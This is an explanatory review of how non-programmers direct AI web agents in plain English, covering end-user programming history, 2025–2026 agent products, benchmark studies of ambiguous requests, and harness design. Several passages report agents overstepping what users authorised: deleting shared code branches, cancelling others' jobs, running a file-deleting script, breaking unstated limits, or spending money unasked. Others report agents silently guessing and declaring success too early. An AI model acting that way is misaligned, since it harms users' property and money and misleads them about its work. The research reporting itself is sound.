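# Non-programmers directing AI agents in plain English to perform web tasks: design, reliability and oversight

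## What it means to direct a web agent in plain English

A web agent is an AI system that carries out a task on websites or online services by choosing and performing a series of actions, such as opening a page, clicking a button or typing into a field. The user makes a request by describing the task in ordinary language. OpenAI released its first web agent for consumers in January 2025. By December 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offered one that works in the Chrome browser. People can use these agents without knowing how to program, which researchers had been trying to make possible for decades.

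Suppose someone has notes about a conference open in a browser tab and types: "Register me for the conference in these notes, choose the vegetarian meal, use my work card if it costs under $200, and stop before you submit." The agent takes the event's name from the notes, then finds and opens the registration page. It uses a language model, an AI system that interprets and produces text, to examine the page and choose an action, then examines the result and chooses the next one. The agent enters the user's name and email address, selects the vegetarian meal, finds the price and, if it is below $200, selects the work card. It stops before submitting and leaves the completed form for the user.

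Programmers have long automated chores like this with a script, a saved list of instructions that a computer runs the same way each time. A script for the conference would have to name every page and field in advance. Where they can, programmers skip the web pages and use an API, a channel through which programs use a service directly. An airline's API, for example, can send a plain list of fares to a travel agency's computer. A small conference may have only a web form, which an agent has to fill in as a person would.

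The agent can often do so under the user's own name because the user is already logged in to the site, a state called a session. After someone enters a password, the site typically leaves a small file, called a cookie, in the browser and treats any request that arrives with it as coming from the account holder. Anyone who controls the browser, or a web agent working in it, can therefore act as the account holder without knowing the password. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*, a help page for users of its discontinued browser, includes an instruction never to share cookie or session files with other people.

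### Programming for people who do not program

End-user programming is when people who aren't professional programmers make a computer carry out new tasks. The most common example is the spreadsheet. A bookkeeper who writes a formula to add up a column has written a small program. In 2005 Christopher Scaffidi, Mary Shaw and Brad Myers projected that the United States would have more than 55 million end-user developers by 2012, compared with fewer than 3 million professional programmers.

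Doing the same for the web proved harder. One long line of research was programming by demonstration, in which a person performs a task once and the system works out a general procedure from the recording. A plain macro recorder only replays what it captured, so a recording of Alice's registration would register Alice again. A demonstration system tries to infer that the name can change each time, while clicking the button is a fixed step.

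Another approach let people type commands without learning exact grammar. Greg Little and Robert Miller showed in 2006 that a program could compare loose keywords, such as "click search button", with the actions possible at that moment and run the closest match. Researchers called this "sloppy" programming because word order and punctuation hardly mattered, though the program still needed some overlap between the user's words and the page's contents.

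IBM's CoScripter, first called Koala, was an add-on for the Firefox browser that recorded a person's actions and saved them as a script in near-English. Other people could find and reuse these scripts on a shared site. *Social scripting* (Lau, 2008) gives uploading a photo and checking a bank balance as typical uses. The need for the tool came from office work. Leshed, Haber and colleagues, in *CoScripter*, interviewed knowledge workers whose companies had put many procedures online, some tedious and frequent, others rare and hard to remember.

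Udell (2007), in *the social scripting continuum*, reproduced a seven-line CoScripter script for updating a Facebook status. Its instructions include entering a password into the "Password:" textbox and clicking the "Login" button. Udell found that the line for the login button had originally named "Password" by mistake. Anyone who can read English can spot and correct an error like that. Mozilla (2007) pointed out that earlier add-ons were not this accessible. Changing a page with Greasemonkey, for instance, took detailed knowledge of JavaScript.

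CoScripter attracted early adopters, and Bogart, Burnett and colleagues collected more than 1,400 of their scripts for *End-user programming in the wild* (2008). But neither CoScripter nor related tools became widely used in households, and IBM eventually discontinued CoScripter. Lau, who worked on it, had already addressed the failure of programming by demonstration (PBD) in a January 2008 IBM report, *Why PBD Systems Fail*.

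Part of the explanation is that these systems still required a lot of their users. Lee and Bederson (2016) observed in *Give the people what they want* that users of scripting tools had to memorise commands and type details accurately, while tools based on examples depended on users supplying good ones. Tools for automated browsing, including CoScripter, also had little ability to calculate, so a condition like "if it costs under $200" would have been difficult for them to handle. And a line that names a button stops working when the site renames the button, so somebody has to notice and repair it.

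Systems that inferred more from each demonstration required less work from users but were harder to trust. McDaniel, writing about demonstration systems that learn what the user intends, called machine learning "temperamental, unreliable, and, to the untrained user, mysterious". This tradeoff helps explain why most people did not bother to automate chores that take five minutes by hand.

### What web users asked for

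Lee and Bederson interviewed 35 web users about what they wanted. Each participant showed them a few recently visited sites, described what was wrong with them, and then imagined being able to hire a team of designers and developers for free. Ten had used a programming language, but none had done any end-user programming on the web, even eight years after the CoScripter field study.

The interviews covered 92 sites and produced 106 complaints. Thirty people complained about annoying advertisements, 20 mentioned having to piece together information from several sources, and seven wanted to automate repetitive work. One participant had to click through a menu and several buttons, then close a window, for every article saved from an academic library. From the 109 improvements participants proposed, Lee and Bederson derived seven functions that a tool for end users should have, though a single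 improvement could need several of them.

| Function | Improvements needing it | What participants had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Modify | 66 | Adding, hiding or highlighting parts of a page |
| Compute | 29 | Filtering a list by a rule, extracting details, arithmetic |
| Interactivity | 29 | Buttons, previews and settings to use while browsing |
| Gather | 18 | Bringing in information from elsewhere on the site or from other sites |
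| Automate | 15 | Filling in forms, downloading files, clicking through a series of boxes |
| Store | 14 | Keeping past form entries, prices or bookmarks |
| Notify | 8 | An email or text message, for example when a price falls |

According to Lee and Bederson, the tools of 2016 generally lacked Interactivity, Store and Notify. Automation, the main selling point of web agents, ranked fifth. That ranking deserves some caution, because asking people how to improve a website invites answers about changing the website. The sample also leaned towards a university, with 15 graduate students and eight IT specialists among the 35 participants. Participants said little about their professional work, where repetitive forms are probably more common. Even so, many wanted help finding, comparing and filtering what was on the screen, which gives some reason to doubt that people mostly want a machine to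 click for them.

### What language models changed

With a language model in the system, the user no longer has to record or edit the steps. A model trained on large amounts of text can connect "vegetarian meal" with an option labelled "meat-free", though the two phrases share no words. It can also work out steps missing from the request, such as closing a pop-up window or going to the second page of a form. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, simple commands such as "schedule a meeting" are enough on popular sites, without step-by-step instructions. Users can still choose to record repetitive tasks.

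Directing a web agent in plain English is still end-user programming in the sense that a non-programmer gets a computer to do something new. But a CoScripter user ended up with a script to read, correct and pass to a colleague, while an agent's user gets the completed form and no script, unless the product also saves the procedure. The agent chooses its steps afresh on each run, which helps it cope when a site has changed, but two runs of the same request can differ.

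### The consumer products

OpenAI released its agent Operator in January 2025 as a preview for American subscribers to its most expensive plan. Operator worked in a browser on OpenAI's computers, and the user watched through a window and took over to log in. In July 2025 OpenAI built the same ability into ChatGPT as an agent mode.

Atlas, released for the Mac on 21 October 2025, was a complete web browser with ChatGPT built in. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, new users could import their bookmarks, saved passwords and browsing history, and subscribers to the Plus, Pro and Business plans got a preview of agent mode. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut Atlas down on 9 August (Notebookcheck, 2026). 9to5Mac described browser tools in a new ChatGPT desktop app as the replacement.

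OpenAI also offered extensions, small programs that users add to their existing browser, so people didn't have to change browsers as Atlas had required. In May 2026 it released a Chrome extension for Codex, its coding agent, that could work in several tabs in the background, according to Neowin's *OpenAI Codex can now work directly in Chrome on macOS and Windows*. ChatGPT also had an extension, and by the end of July its side panel could answer questions about a user's open tabs, as an OpenAI post in TechRadar's *I gave ChatGPT access to my mess of open Chrome tabs* shows.

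On 15 October 2026 OpenAI extended this to taking actions. *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (Rijo, 2026) describes the extension's two modes. In Chat, ChatGPT gathers information from the open tabs. In Work, it controls the tabs and can send messages, fill in forms and download files on sites where the user is typically already signed in. It can also fill forms with details from the user's ChatGPT history, according to *ChatGPT can now do more in Google Chrome* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI announced the update for all ChatGPT plans, though Rijo could not establish whether tab control works on every plan. One of OpenAI's sample prompts, very similar to the conference request, has ChatGPT complete a registration form from an event brief "and stop before submitting".

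OpenAI has also begun to offer agents that work without a person at the screen. These agents, called "dots", have their own cloud computer and keep working towards a goal between conversations (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). They began reaching subscribers to some of the more expensive plans at the end of September.

Google's counterpart is auto browse, a feature of the Gemini assistant in Chrome. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* lists shopping, booking travel and making restaurant reservations among its uses. Since 30 July 2026, Gemini Spark, another Google agent, has been able to work through Chrome and, with permission, use accounts the user is logged in to (Coimbra and Dsilva, 2026, *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome*). Auto browse came to Android phones in the United States in August, with confirmation prompts before certain sensitive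 actions (Sood, 2026, *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades*). At first only subscribers to Google's two most expensive AI plans could use auto browse. On 4 December Google opened it to the cheaper AI Plus plan in the United States and India (McNeal, 2026, *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*).

Anthropic opened Claude in Chrome, also an extension, to all paying subscribers in December 2025, according to its *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025). The extension can run tasks on a schedule and send a notification when one finishes, which covers some of what Lee and Bederson's participants wanted under Notify. Perplexity, known for its AI search engine, also had an AI browser on the market by the time MacRumors published *ChatGPT Atlas Browser Gains Vertical Tabs, Passkeys, and More* (2025).

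### Supervising work one cannot read

All these products leave a good deal of supervision to the user. OpenAI advises people who use Codex in Chrome to keep highly sensitive data out of browser tasks unless the task requires it and they are "present to review each prompt". Anthropic calls its own extension "still risky", yet it also advertises that Claude keeps working after the user switches tabs. The newer version of its side panel starts in a mode where Claude reviews its own actions for safety and pauses only when something needs approval.

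The user may be badly placed to do this job. A CoScripter user could read all seven lines before running them. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, the steps go by quickly, and someone who has never programmed cannot read any code it writes. People do not reliably read plain language either. One of Lee and Bederson's interviewees said of permission requests on important sites, "I just press the 'agree' button without reading."

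In the conference example, the user can check in a few seconds that the completed form has the vegetarian meal and the right card. But the form may not show whether the agent found the organiser's own site or a reseller's, or which boxes it ticked on earlier pages. Someone filling in the form by hand would have seen each of those pages.

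## How a request is interpreted, and what it leaves out

The one-sentence conference request doesn't cover every decision the agent has to make. The user states the task, the meal and where to find the event's name. The user also tells the agent to stop before submitting the form and not to choose the work card if the price is $200 or more. The agent has to infer other details, such as that the registration is for the user and not for a colleague mentioned in the notes.

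The request leaves out other details the agent needs. The site may sell a standard ticket and a more expensive one that includes a workshop. The form may ask for a name to print on the badge, and the user may be Katherine on her passport and Kate at work. If the ticket costs $190 before tax and $209 after it, the agent can use the work card only if the spending limit excludes tax. The user also hasn't said what to do if the price is over the limit. She might want to pay with her own card, ask her manager or not go.

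When a request leaves something out, the agent can ask the user, make an assumption and tell the user, make an assumption silently, or stop. Each option has a different drawback for the user.

| Gap | Ask | Assume and say so | Assume silently | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which ticket | She has to be there to answer | She reads a line and may have to change the ticket | She may miss the workshop, or pay for one she didn't want | She chooses the ticket and finishes the form herself |
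| Name format | An interruption over something she could fix in seconds | A line to read | Perhaps the wrong name on her badge | An unfinished form, over a trifle |
| Whether tax counts | A short question | She may have to switch cards before submitting | She may break her employer's spending rule | She works out the total and picks the card |
| Price over the limit | A question she probably expects | She may have to undo the agent's choice of card | A charge she finds later on her own card | Very little, since she has to decide anyway |

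Because this user wants to submit the form herself, she can easily correct most wrong assumptions if she notices them. The agent can reasonably use the name on her account and tell her it did so. It should ask which ticket she wants if the options differ in price or content. It has little reason to leave any of the four unmentioned, since a one-line note takes so little effort.

### The abstraction gap

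People describe goals at a level that a computer cannot act on directly. A browser has no "register me" action, so something has to translate the goal into smaller steps. The user has to choose words, at the right level of detail, that the system will reliably turn into the right actions. Researchers call this problem abstraction matching.

*What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) studied how people word requests to a spreadsheet system that turns typed questions into code. The system used Codex, an early OpenAI model that shares its name with the later coding agent. Older systems often rejected wording they couldn't process, but a language model acts on almost any wording, which makes it harder for people to learn which phrases work.

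Liu and colleagues' solution was grounded abstraction matching. After the model wrote the code, the system translated it back into plain English steps that the user could have typed to get the same result. The user could then edit and resubmit the steps. In one task, people had to find how many Super Bowls New Orleans had won, and the model sometimes counted the games the city had hosted. The restated steps mentioned the "Host City" column, and one participant saw the mistake immediately and directed the system to the "Winner" column.

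The researchers tested this on 24 people. Half saw the restated steps, and the other half used an interface built on existing advice about phrasing questions. Everyone finished all three tasks. The group with restated steps took about 33 minutes on average, compared with 28 for the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The groups also did not differ significantly in how many queries they needed or how they rated the tool.

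The two groups did differ in how they recovered from errors. People who saw the restated steps built on a partial answer 19 times, compared with seven times in the other group, which more often threw away work that was half right. In interviews, those who saw the steps also said the results were easier to check and trust. The evidence is modest, because the tables had only about 25 rows and 14 of the 24 participants were at least moderately experienced programmers. Still, restated steps would help with the conference request. A step such as "compare the price before tax with $200" would reveal the agent's assumption about tax while the user could still change it.

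### How often agents ask

An agent can report an assumption only if it noticed there was a choice to make. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) gave nine AI models 30 deliberately ambiguous computer tasks. In one, the user asked the agent to run the script that tidies a folder, but the folder contained two scripts. Agents often picked one by its name without reading it, and that script deleted all the files. On average, the models set out to act on a harmful assumption in 74% of the ambiguous tasks. This is not an everyday error rate, because the researchers designed the tasks to provoke such assumptions, and the models are now old.

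Newer models are much better at carrying out tasks, but they still ask few questions. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 130 phone tasks with missing details. Each agent had a log of 3,051 past events from an invented user's phone and could question another AI model that played the user. For the request "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the log showed which restaurant, but only the user knew the time and party size.

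The best model, Claude Opus 5, completed 91.6% of the required actions but got every detail right in only 47.7% of the tasks. Its questions covered about 44% of the details that only the user could supply, and no other model's questions covered more.

Ning and colleagues found two ways agents went wrong when they didn't ask the user for missing details. In a "silent guess", the agent identified a missing detail but filled it in anyway. One model often considered in its reasoning whether to ask, then justified guessing instead. In a "silent default", the agent didn't detect the gap. For example, when the user asked for a round trip without giving dates, the agent left the app's pre-filled dates in place. The same mistake can happen on conference forms that open with a ticket already selected.

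The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 5 look for gaps in the request and ask about them before it started work. Its success rate rose from 39.2% to 53.8%. It contacted the user an average of 1.37 times per task, up from 0.24, and more than half of what it asked for was unnecessary or repeated. The extra questions still seem worthwhile if they get the booking right. The benefit may be smaller in ordinary use, where an app's defaults are often correct, because the task writers avoided details that matched the defaults where possible.

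An agent can complete a task correctly by guessing what the user meant. *EgoUseBench* (2026) reviews 78 successful runs in which the user's request was ambiguous and the agent had to choose an item on a website. In 20 of the 23 successful runs by one model, Terra, it chose the right item while at least two readings of the request were still possible. The results for Gemini and Doubao were similar. Another user could have typed the same words, meant a different item and got the wrong one.

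Clearer instructions help some models more than others. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) rewrote a set of desktop tasks to state explicitly what would count as success. GPT-5's success rate rose from 57.6% to 68.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose only from 70.2% to 73.1%. When a simulated user explained what had gone wrong after each failure and let the agent retry up to five times, GPT-5 reached 73.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 77.4%. The clarifications came from the programs that graded the tasks. Most users could not explain what they want so precisely, so their gains would probably be smaller.

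What a user leaves out of a request also affects how the agent performs. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 48 tasks in more than 20,000 runs, with either full instructions or instructions missing the goal, the background information or the limits on what the agent could do. The agents worked with software tools instead of web pages. They completed 77.0% of the tasks with full instructions but only 13.8% without a stated goal, a failure that a user would notice. Without stated limits they completed 77.5%, but every one of those runs broke a limit that the full instructions had included.

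This test is harsh because agents can't follow a rule they have never seen. But the agents rarely asked which limits applied, and users can't tell from a finished task that anything went wrong. Huang and colleagues advise users to state limits and goals before anything else. In the conference request, a user who forgets to say "stop before you submit" could end up with an unwanted purchase, which is worse than the bad lunch that could result from forgetting to mention the meal.

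Agents also have to ask about the right things. In *PersonaCUABench*, by Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), simulated users phrased 74 web tasks in their own words, which lowered the completion rate of all nine models tested. Only 24% of the 609 questions the agents asked were about a requirement the user had left out. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask a question did not make up for its lower completion rate. *InteractWeb-Bench* (2026) found that website-building agents tended to write extra code to cover missing requirements when they should have asked about them.

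Li and colleagues also found that the scoring penalized some agents for stopping when the user wanted them to. This happened in 11.2% of the cases where an agent scored lower with the new wording. In one case, an agent prepared an offer to a freelancer and stopped before sending it. The grading program recorded a failure, but the simulated user gave the agent five out of five. An agent that obeyed the last clause of the conference request would also fail this kind of test.

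### Why Johnny can't use agents

Unlike simulated users, who always know what they want, real people may not know what to tell an agent. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025) found this by comparing the marketing of AI agents with what happened when people used them.

The study began with a review of 102 products sold as AI agents, excluding those for specialists. The advertised uses fell into three groups: operating other software for the user, creating things such as slides and websites, and finding or analysing information. Of the 102 products, 98 retrieved information, but only 18 worked through direct commands or control of a user interface, which the conference request depends on.

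Next, the researchers watched 31 people in the United States use OpenAI's Operator and Manus, a general-purpose agent with its own browser and files. None had used an AI agent before, although 20 used other generative AI tools daily or almost daily. Each person was given two of three tasks, with 20 minutes for each: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and working out how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. The researchers chose simple, familiar tasks and checked beforehand that the agents could do them.

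Participants generally succeeded, and most were impressed, though some of their enthusiasm may have come from novelty. On a standard usability questionnaire scored out of 100, average scores ranged from 69.2 for making slides with Operator to 90.6 for making them with Manus. Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, and Shome and colleagues identified five barriers that made the agents harder to use.

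People didn't know what the agents could do. Some typed only the first step of a task, and the agent treated it as the whole job. Others tried to put everything into a perfect opening request. When Operator asked people to take over the browser and sign in to Google Slides, some thought they were supposed to make the slides themselves, and one complained, "You're throwing the job back at me."

Trust was another barrier, because the agents gave people little reason to rely on them before starting work. One participant did not want to hand over a Google account. Another noticed that the agent planning a trip had never asked whether to book one bed or two.

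The agents also adapted poorly to how each person liked to work. Some participants wanted to help design every slide and others wanted only the finished product, but the agents mostly treated everyone like the second group. One person asked for slides about bats and got photographs with hardly any text, which would have suited only a bat expert.

Participants found it tiring both to read the agents' messages and to explain what they wanted. The agents sent so many progress messages that one participant called it "non-stop spewing". Participants also struggled to put their preferences into words, such as how they might weigh a flight's number of stops against its time of day and frequent-flyer miles. Preferences could go unstated because, as one participant said, "it doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it".

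The last barrier was that the agents often failed to detect their own limits. Operator repeatedly got stuck on slide-making websites that it could not control, usually without showing an error message. Many participants blamed their own wording and kept rewriting the request until the interviewer stepped in.

Some of these findings will be out of date by now, since OpenAI has replaced Operator and newer agents are more capable. The participants were mostly young, well-educated and used to AI, so a broader group might have struggled more. Only the holiday task was mainly about operating websites, and it ended with an itinerary, so the study provides little evidence about how people behave when an agent is about to spend their money.

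### Doing more than the user authorised

An agent can understand a request and still take a step the user would not have approved while trying to help with the user's real goal. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour. In an honest mistake, the agent instead misjudges what its action will affect, for example by treating a shared file as its own.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's log of incidents with Claude Code, its agent for programmers. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code, and it can be stored on the programmer's own computer, on a shared server or on both. The agent searched the server for branches that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, and the deletion could have destroyed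 colleagues' work.

Another user typed "cancel my job", meaning a program running, or waiting to run, on a group of shared computers. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to someone else. This is close to an honest mistake, since the agent may have believed it had found the right job, but the user had never confirmed which one to cancel, and asking would have taken seconds.

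Claude Code can use a separate AI model to block actions the user has not authorized. Anthropic gave that model the rule that "everything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise". An agent would be useless if this rule applied to every field of a web form, because filling in a form is mostly a series of small choices. Anthropic avoids this problem by letting low-risk actions, such as reading files, skip the check.

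The same distinction applies to the conference. Selecting a ticket on a form that the user will review does little harm. But suppose the price is $230 and the agent submits the form with the user's personal card so that she doesn't lose her place. The agent has correctly identified her goal of attending, but it has ignored one instruction and spent money she never offered. Signing her up for a sponsor's mailing list to get a discount would be a smaller example of the same problem.

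### When controls work better than words

Some things are easier to choose than to describe. Direct manipulation lets a person change something with visible controls, such as menus and sliders, and see the result at once. Ziegler, Cao and colleagues compared this with typed requests in *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026). They asked 18 people, 12 of them data journalists, to recreate published maps. Half of the participants were experienced in the programming language used, and half were beginners or close to it.

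Each person used three tools: a map editor with controls, the same editor with an added box for typed requests, and GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that wrote the map's code from typed requests alone.

| Tool | People who finished within 30 minutes | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Controls only | 18 of 18 | 5 min 17 s |
| Controls and typed requests | 18 of 18 | 7 min 11 s |
| Typed requests only | 9 of 18 | More than 30 min |

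When people could use either menus or typed requests, they made only 6.14% of their edits by typing. The menus showed what was possible, so people could recognise the option they wanted without recalling its name. They could also make one change at a time and see what it did. One participant found the controls difficult but never typed a request because they weren't sure whether it had to be in technical terms.

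The comparison probably understates how well written requests work. The map editor was built for this job and always produced a visible map. With Copilot, people had to copy code into another program, and over half of them at some point got code that displayed nothing. Current models would probably make fewer such errors. People's preference for controls over written requests when one editor offered both is stronger evidence, although it also comes from a task where they could judge most changes by looking.

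Typed requests were better for repetitive work. Participants used them to copy one map layer's style to another, or to set a whole series of colour boundaries with a single rule. Using the map editor's controls first seemed to teach people what to type. Three of the four beginners who finished with Copilot had already used the editor, and participants who had used it often borrowed its terms in their requests.

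The conference request contains both kinds of choice. The $200 rule is easy to type, and few registration forms have a control for it. The ticket is easier to pick from a list, because the user may not know which tickets are on sale until she sees them. Shome and colleagues recommend that agents let people select from known options, which would also make clarifying questions less burdensome. The agent could apply the price rule, then show the tickets with their prices and let the user click one.

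## How the agent reads pages, writes code and acts

To show the user a list of tickets, an agent must first find the list on the page. It repeatedly observes the page and acts on it until the language model marks the task as finished or something stops it. An ordinary program around the model, called a harness, gathers the information for each choice and passes the chosen action to the browser.

### One form, step by step

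The model has no memory of its own between steps, so at each step the harness sends it the user's request, the list of actions it may take, a record of earlier steps and the current state of the page. The model replies with a short text stating the next action. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) tested agents whose harness numbers every element on the page. The reply "fill('12', 'hello')" makes the harness type "hello" into element 12.

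The conference form might take four steps:

| Step | State of the page sent to the model | Action the model returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty form, with a name box numbered 12 | Type "Katherine" and her surname into 12 |
| 2 | Name filled in, meal menu numbered 15 | Select "Vegetarian" in 15 |
| 3 | Meal selected, total of $190, card menu numbered 21 | Select the work card in 21 |
| 4 | Completed form, with a "Submit" button numbered 30 | Stop and tell the user the form is ready |

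If choosing the vegetarian meal opens a new box about allergies, the box appears in the next observation and the agent can deal with it. The agent can also detect that a click had no effect and try something else. It may still stop too early, because the model itself judges whether the task is complete. Most harnesses also limit the number of steps, and the limit was 15 in Enomoto and colleagues' tests.

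Sending more history helps a little. GPT-5.1 completed 55.8% of Enomoto and colleagues' tasks when it received only the current page, and 58.8% when it also received the last four pages. But the input grew from about 6,700 tokens per step to 26,000. A token is a piece of text, usually a short word or part of a longer one, and companies charge for model use by the token. When the harness sent only what had changed over the last nine steps, GPT-5.1 did just as well with about 13,700 tokens.

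### What the agent can observe

A harness can show the model a page as a screenshot, as its source code or as an accessibility tree. The source code is the HTML that a site sends to the browser, including many instructions that visitors don't see. The accessibility tree is a structured list of the page's text, buttons and fields. Browsers supply it to screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people.

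*TimeWarp* (2026) shows an early version of Wikipedia's home page in all three forms. The source gives each link's address and several technical attributes, while the tree has a line such as "link 'Home', clickable, visible". The difference can be much larger on a modern site. In an example from *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a single box for a parcel's weight took more than 100 lines of source code but only a few lines of the tree.

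Each form can leave out something the agent needs to register for the conference:

| | Price printed inside a picture | Tickets further down the page | Cookie notice covering the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Readable | Missing until the agent scrolls | Visible |
| Page source | Missing unless the site describes the picture in words | Usually included | Included, but the model has to work out that it covers the form |
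| Accessibility tree | Missing unless the site describes the picture in words | Usually included | Often included, with nothing to show that it covers the form |

An agent that uses the tree depends on the site's developers to label their pages carefully, and many don't. Some harnesses try to fill the gaps. The harness in *Region4Web* (2026) adds the file address of an unlabelled picture or the destination of an unlabelled link. This may be enough to identify a link to the ticket page, but a picture's file name is unlikely to include the price.

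A missing label can make an agent fail a task. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Web$hell*, asked agents to find an old article in a news archive. One agent's view of the page showed the search form as a text box and a button with no labels. The agent ignored the form and kept clicking "load more" until it ran out of steps. Another agent, which was given the same form with its label, searched for the article and reached it.

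Source code contains the most detail, but only some models benefit from it. Enomoto and colleagues compared the forms on 330 office tasks, such as filling in records and sorting lists. GPT-5.1's success rate rose from 55.8% with the tree to 73.3% with the source, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 52.4% to 67.0%. A small open model, gpt-oss-20b, fell from 46.4% to 27.6%, partly because it tried to use elements that didn't exist. The source also included layout details, and the stronger models less often clicked something that covered the intended button.

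Most of the improvement was in filtering lists, sorting them and reading charts. On forms, nearly all the models did slightly worse with the source, which was more than eight times as long as the tree. The tree would therefore often be the better choice for a form like the conference's, provided the site has labelled its fields.

Combining two forms of a page has had mixed results. Adding a screenshot to the tree raised GPT-5.1's success rate by 3.9 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 1.2. Kim and colleagues combined trees with plain text taken from pages and added a search engine. Their agent completed 74.0% of 100 web tasks, compared with an average of 54.7% for agents that only used a browser. It cost about twice as much to run, partly because it kept reading the same page in both forms.

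### Clicking, calling tools and writing code

The most general way to act is to click and type as a person would. The model can identify its target by a position on the screen or, as in the form above, by the number of an element. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenGCUA* that acting on an element directly doesn't move the user's mouse pointer or bring the window to the front, so the user can keep working. Clicking at a position works even when the page has no usable labels.

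An agent can also call a tool, which is an API or another ready-made function. A tool for the conference might register an attendee in one action, given a name, ticket type and meal. But an agent can call only the tools that somebody has built, and most work with only one application or site.

The third option is for the model to write a short program, which the harness runs. A program can include clicks, tool calls and calculations, and which of these run can depend on earlier results. Many agents have all three options. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes an agent that can click, type, run commands, call APIs, and ask the user for missing information or for approval before a payment.

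A program for the conference form could look like this in pseudocode, a simplified notation for people to read:

```
1  form = open_page("conference registration")
2  type_into(form, "Full name", user_name)
3  select(form, "Meal", "Vegetarian")
4  total = read_price(form, "Total")
5  if total < 200: select(form, "Pay with", "Work card")
6  else: ask_user("The total is", total, "How do you want to pay?")
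7  show_to_user(form)
```

Line 1 opens the registration page and names it "form" so that later lines can refer to it. Line 2 types the user's name into the box labelled "Full name", and line 3 selects the vegetarian meal. Line 4 reads the price and stores it as "total". If the total is below $200, line 5 selects the work card; otherwise, line 6 prompts the user for a payment method. Line 7 shows her the form. No line clicks "Submit", so the program can't register her by itself.

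An agent that clicked through the form would call the model before every action. Here the model writes the program once, and the comparison in line 5 runs without another call. For a single form this saves a few seconds. If the user had to register 40 colleagues from a spreadsheet, the program could repeat the same lines for every row. Code also suits tasks like sorting several hundred hotels by price or adding up a year of invoices, where a model reading one page after another could miss an entry.

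The program fails when the page differs from what the model predicted. If the site calls the menu "Dietary requirements", line 3 finds nothing called "Meal". Line 4 may read the total before the site has added tax. If the program stops reading "$1,150" at the comma, it gets $1 and selects the work card. An agent that looked at the page after each action might notice such a mistake, but a program registering 40 people could repeat it 40 times. Code is also little help when the agent has to judge something by eye, such as which seat on a plan is nearest the stage.

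### How the three compare in tests

Steiner, Peeters and Bizer built four imitation online shops and gave agents 91 shopping tasks, from finding a product to paying for it. In *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025), they compared agents that browsed the shops' pages with agents that used more direct routes. Two of those routes, MCP and NLWeb, are ways for a site to offer tools to an agent. The other was a search index, a searchable copy of the shops' text that the researchers had prepared, together with functions for buying. The results are averages across four models from 2025:

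| Route | Tasks completed | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing pages | 57% | 241,000 | $0.52 | 291 s |
| MCP tools | 62% | 140,000 | $0.27 | 62 s |
| NLWeb | 64% | 71,000 | $0.10 | 53 s |
| Search index | 68% | 47,000 | $0.10 | 50 s |

The direct routes made shopping much faster and cheaper, but the difference in success is harder to interpret. The agents using them had a search system that matched products by meaning, while the browsing agents had to use each shop's own search box. Once the agent knew what to buy, the direct routes were barely more reliable. On the 15 tasks that involved filling a cart or checking out, the browsing agents completed 77% on average and the others 80% to 82%. GPT-4.1 completed all 15 by browsing and only 11 with MCP tools.

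Zhou and colleagues tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, with two setups on OSWorld-v2, a test of general computer work that isn't limited to websites. In the first, the agents could only click and type, though they could send several actions at once. In the second, they could write programs, had direct access to commands and could decide when to take a screenshot. All eight models did better with the second setup. Their average score, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, was 19.6 points higher, and they needed 53% fewer steps.

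That version changed several things together, so code alone doesn't account for the whole gain. In a narrower comparison, both groups of agents could click and run commands, but only one could combine these actions in programs. The programs added 6.1 points and reduced steps by 14.8%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from being able to work with something other than the screen, and a smaller part from writing programs.

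Agents also have to use the tools they are given. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the same tools to two versions of a small model in *Screenshots or Tools?*. The version that reasons before it answers improved by 4.0 percentage points, while the other got worse by 5.9 points because it often ignored the tools, got their names wrong or declared success too early. Even the better version used a tool in only 55 of the 230 tasks where one could have helped. Larger models probably choose better, since all eight of Zhou and colleagues' models gained from more options.

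A tool can also report success when nothing has changed. Fan and colleagues give the example of a find-and-replace command that runs without an error but replaces no words. Looking at the document would reveal the problem, which is a good reason to check the page even after a tool or program reports that it has finished.

### Where the code runs

Code written by a model may contain mistakes that the user can't spot, so developers often run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a program can reach only the files and connections it has been given. A container, one common kind of sandbox, packages a program with its own set of files and separates it from the rest of the computer, so that even if the program deletes everything it can find, the user's other files survive.

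A sandbox protects the user's computer much better than it protects her affairs on the web. Orders the agent places from inside a container are still real. Once the user logs in to a site through a browser in the container, the agent can use that session just as it could in her ordinary browser.

OpenAI's Operator ran in a separate browser and could use only the accounts the user logged in to there, whereas an agent in a Chrome extension can also reach accounts unrelated to the task.

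### How Magentic-UI puts the parts together

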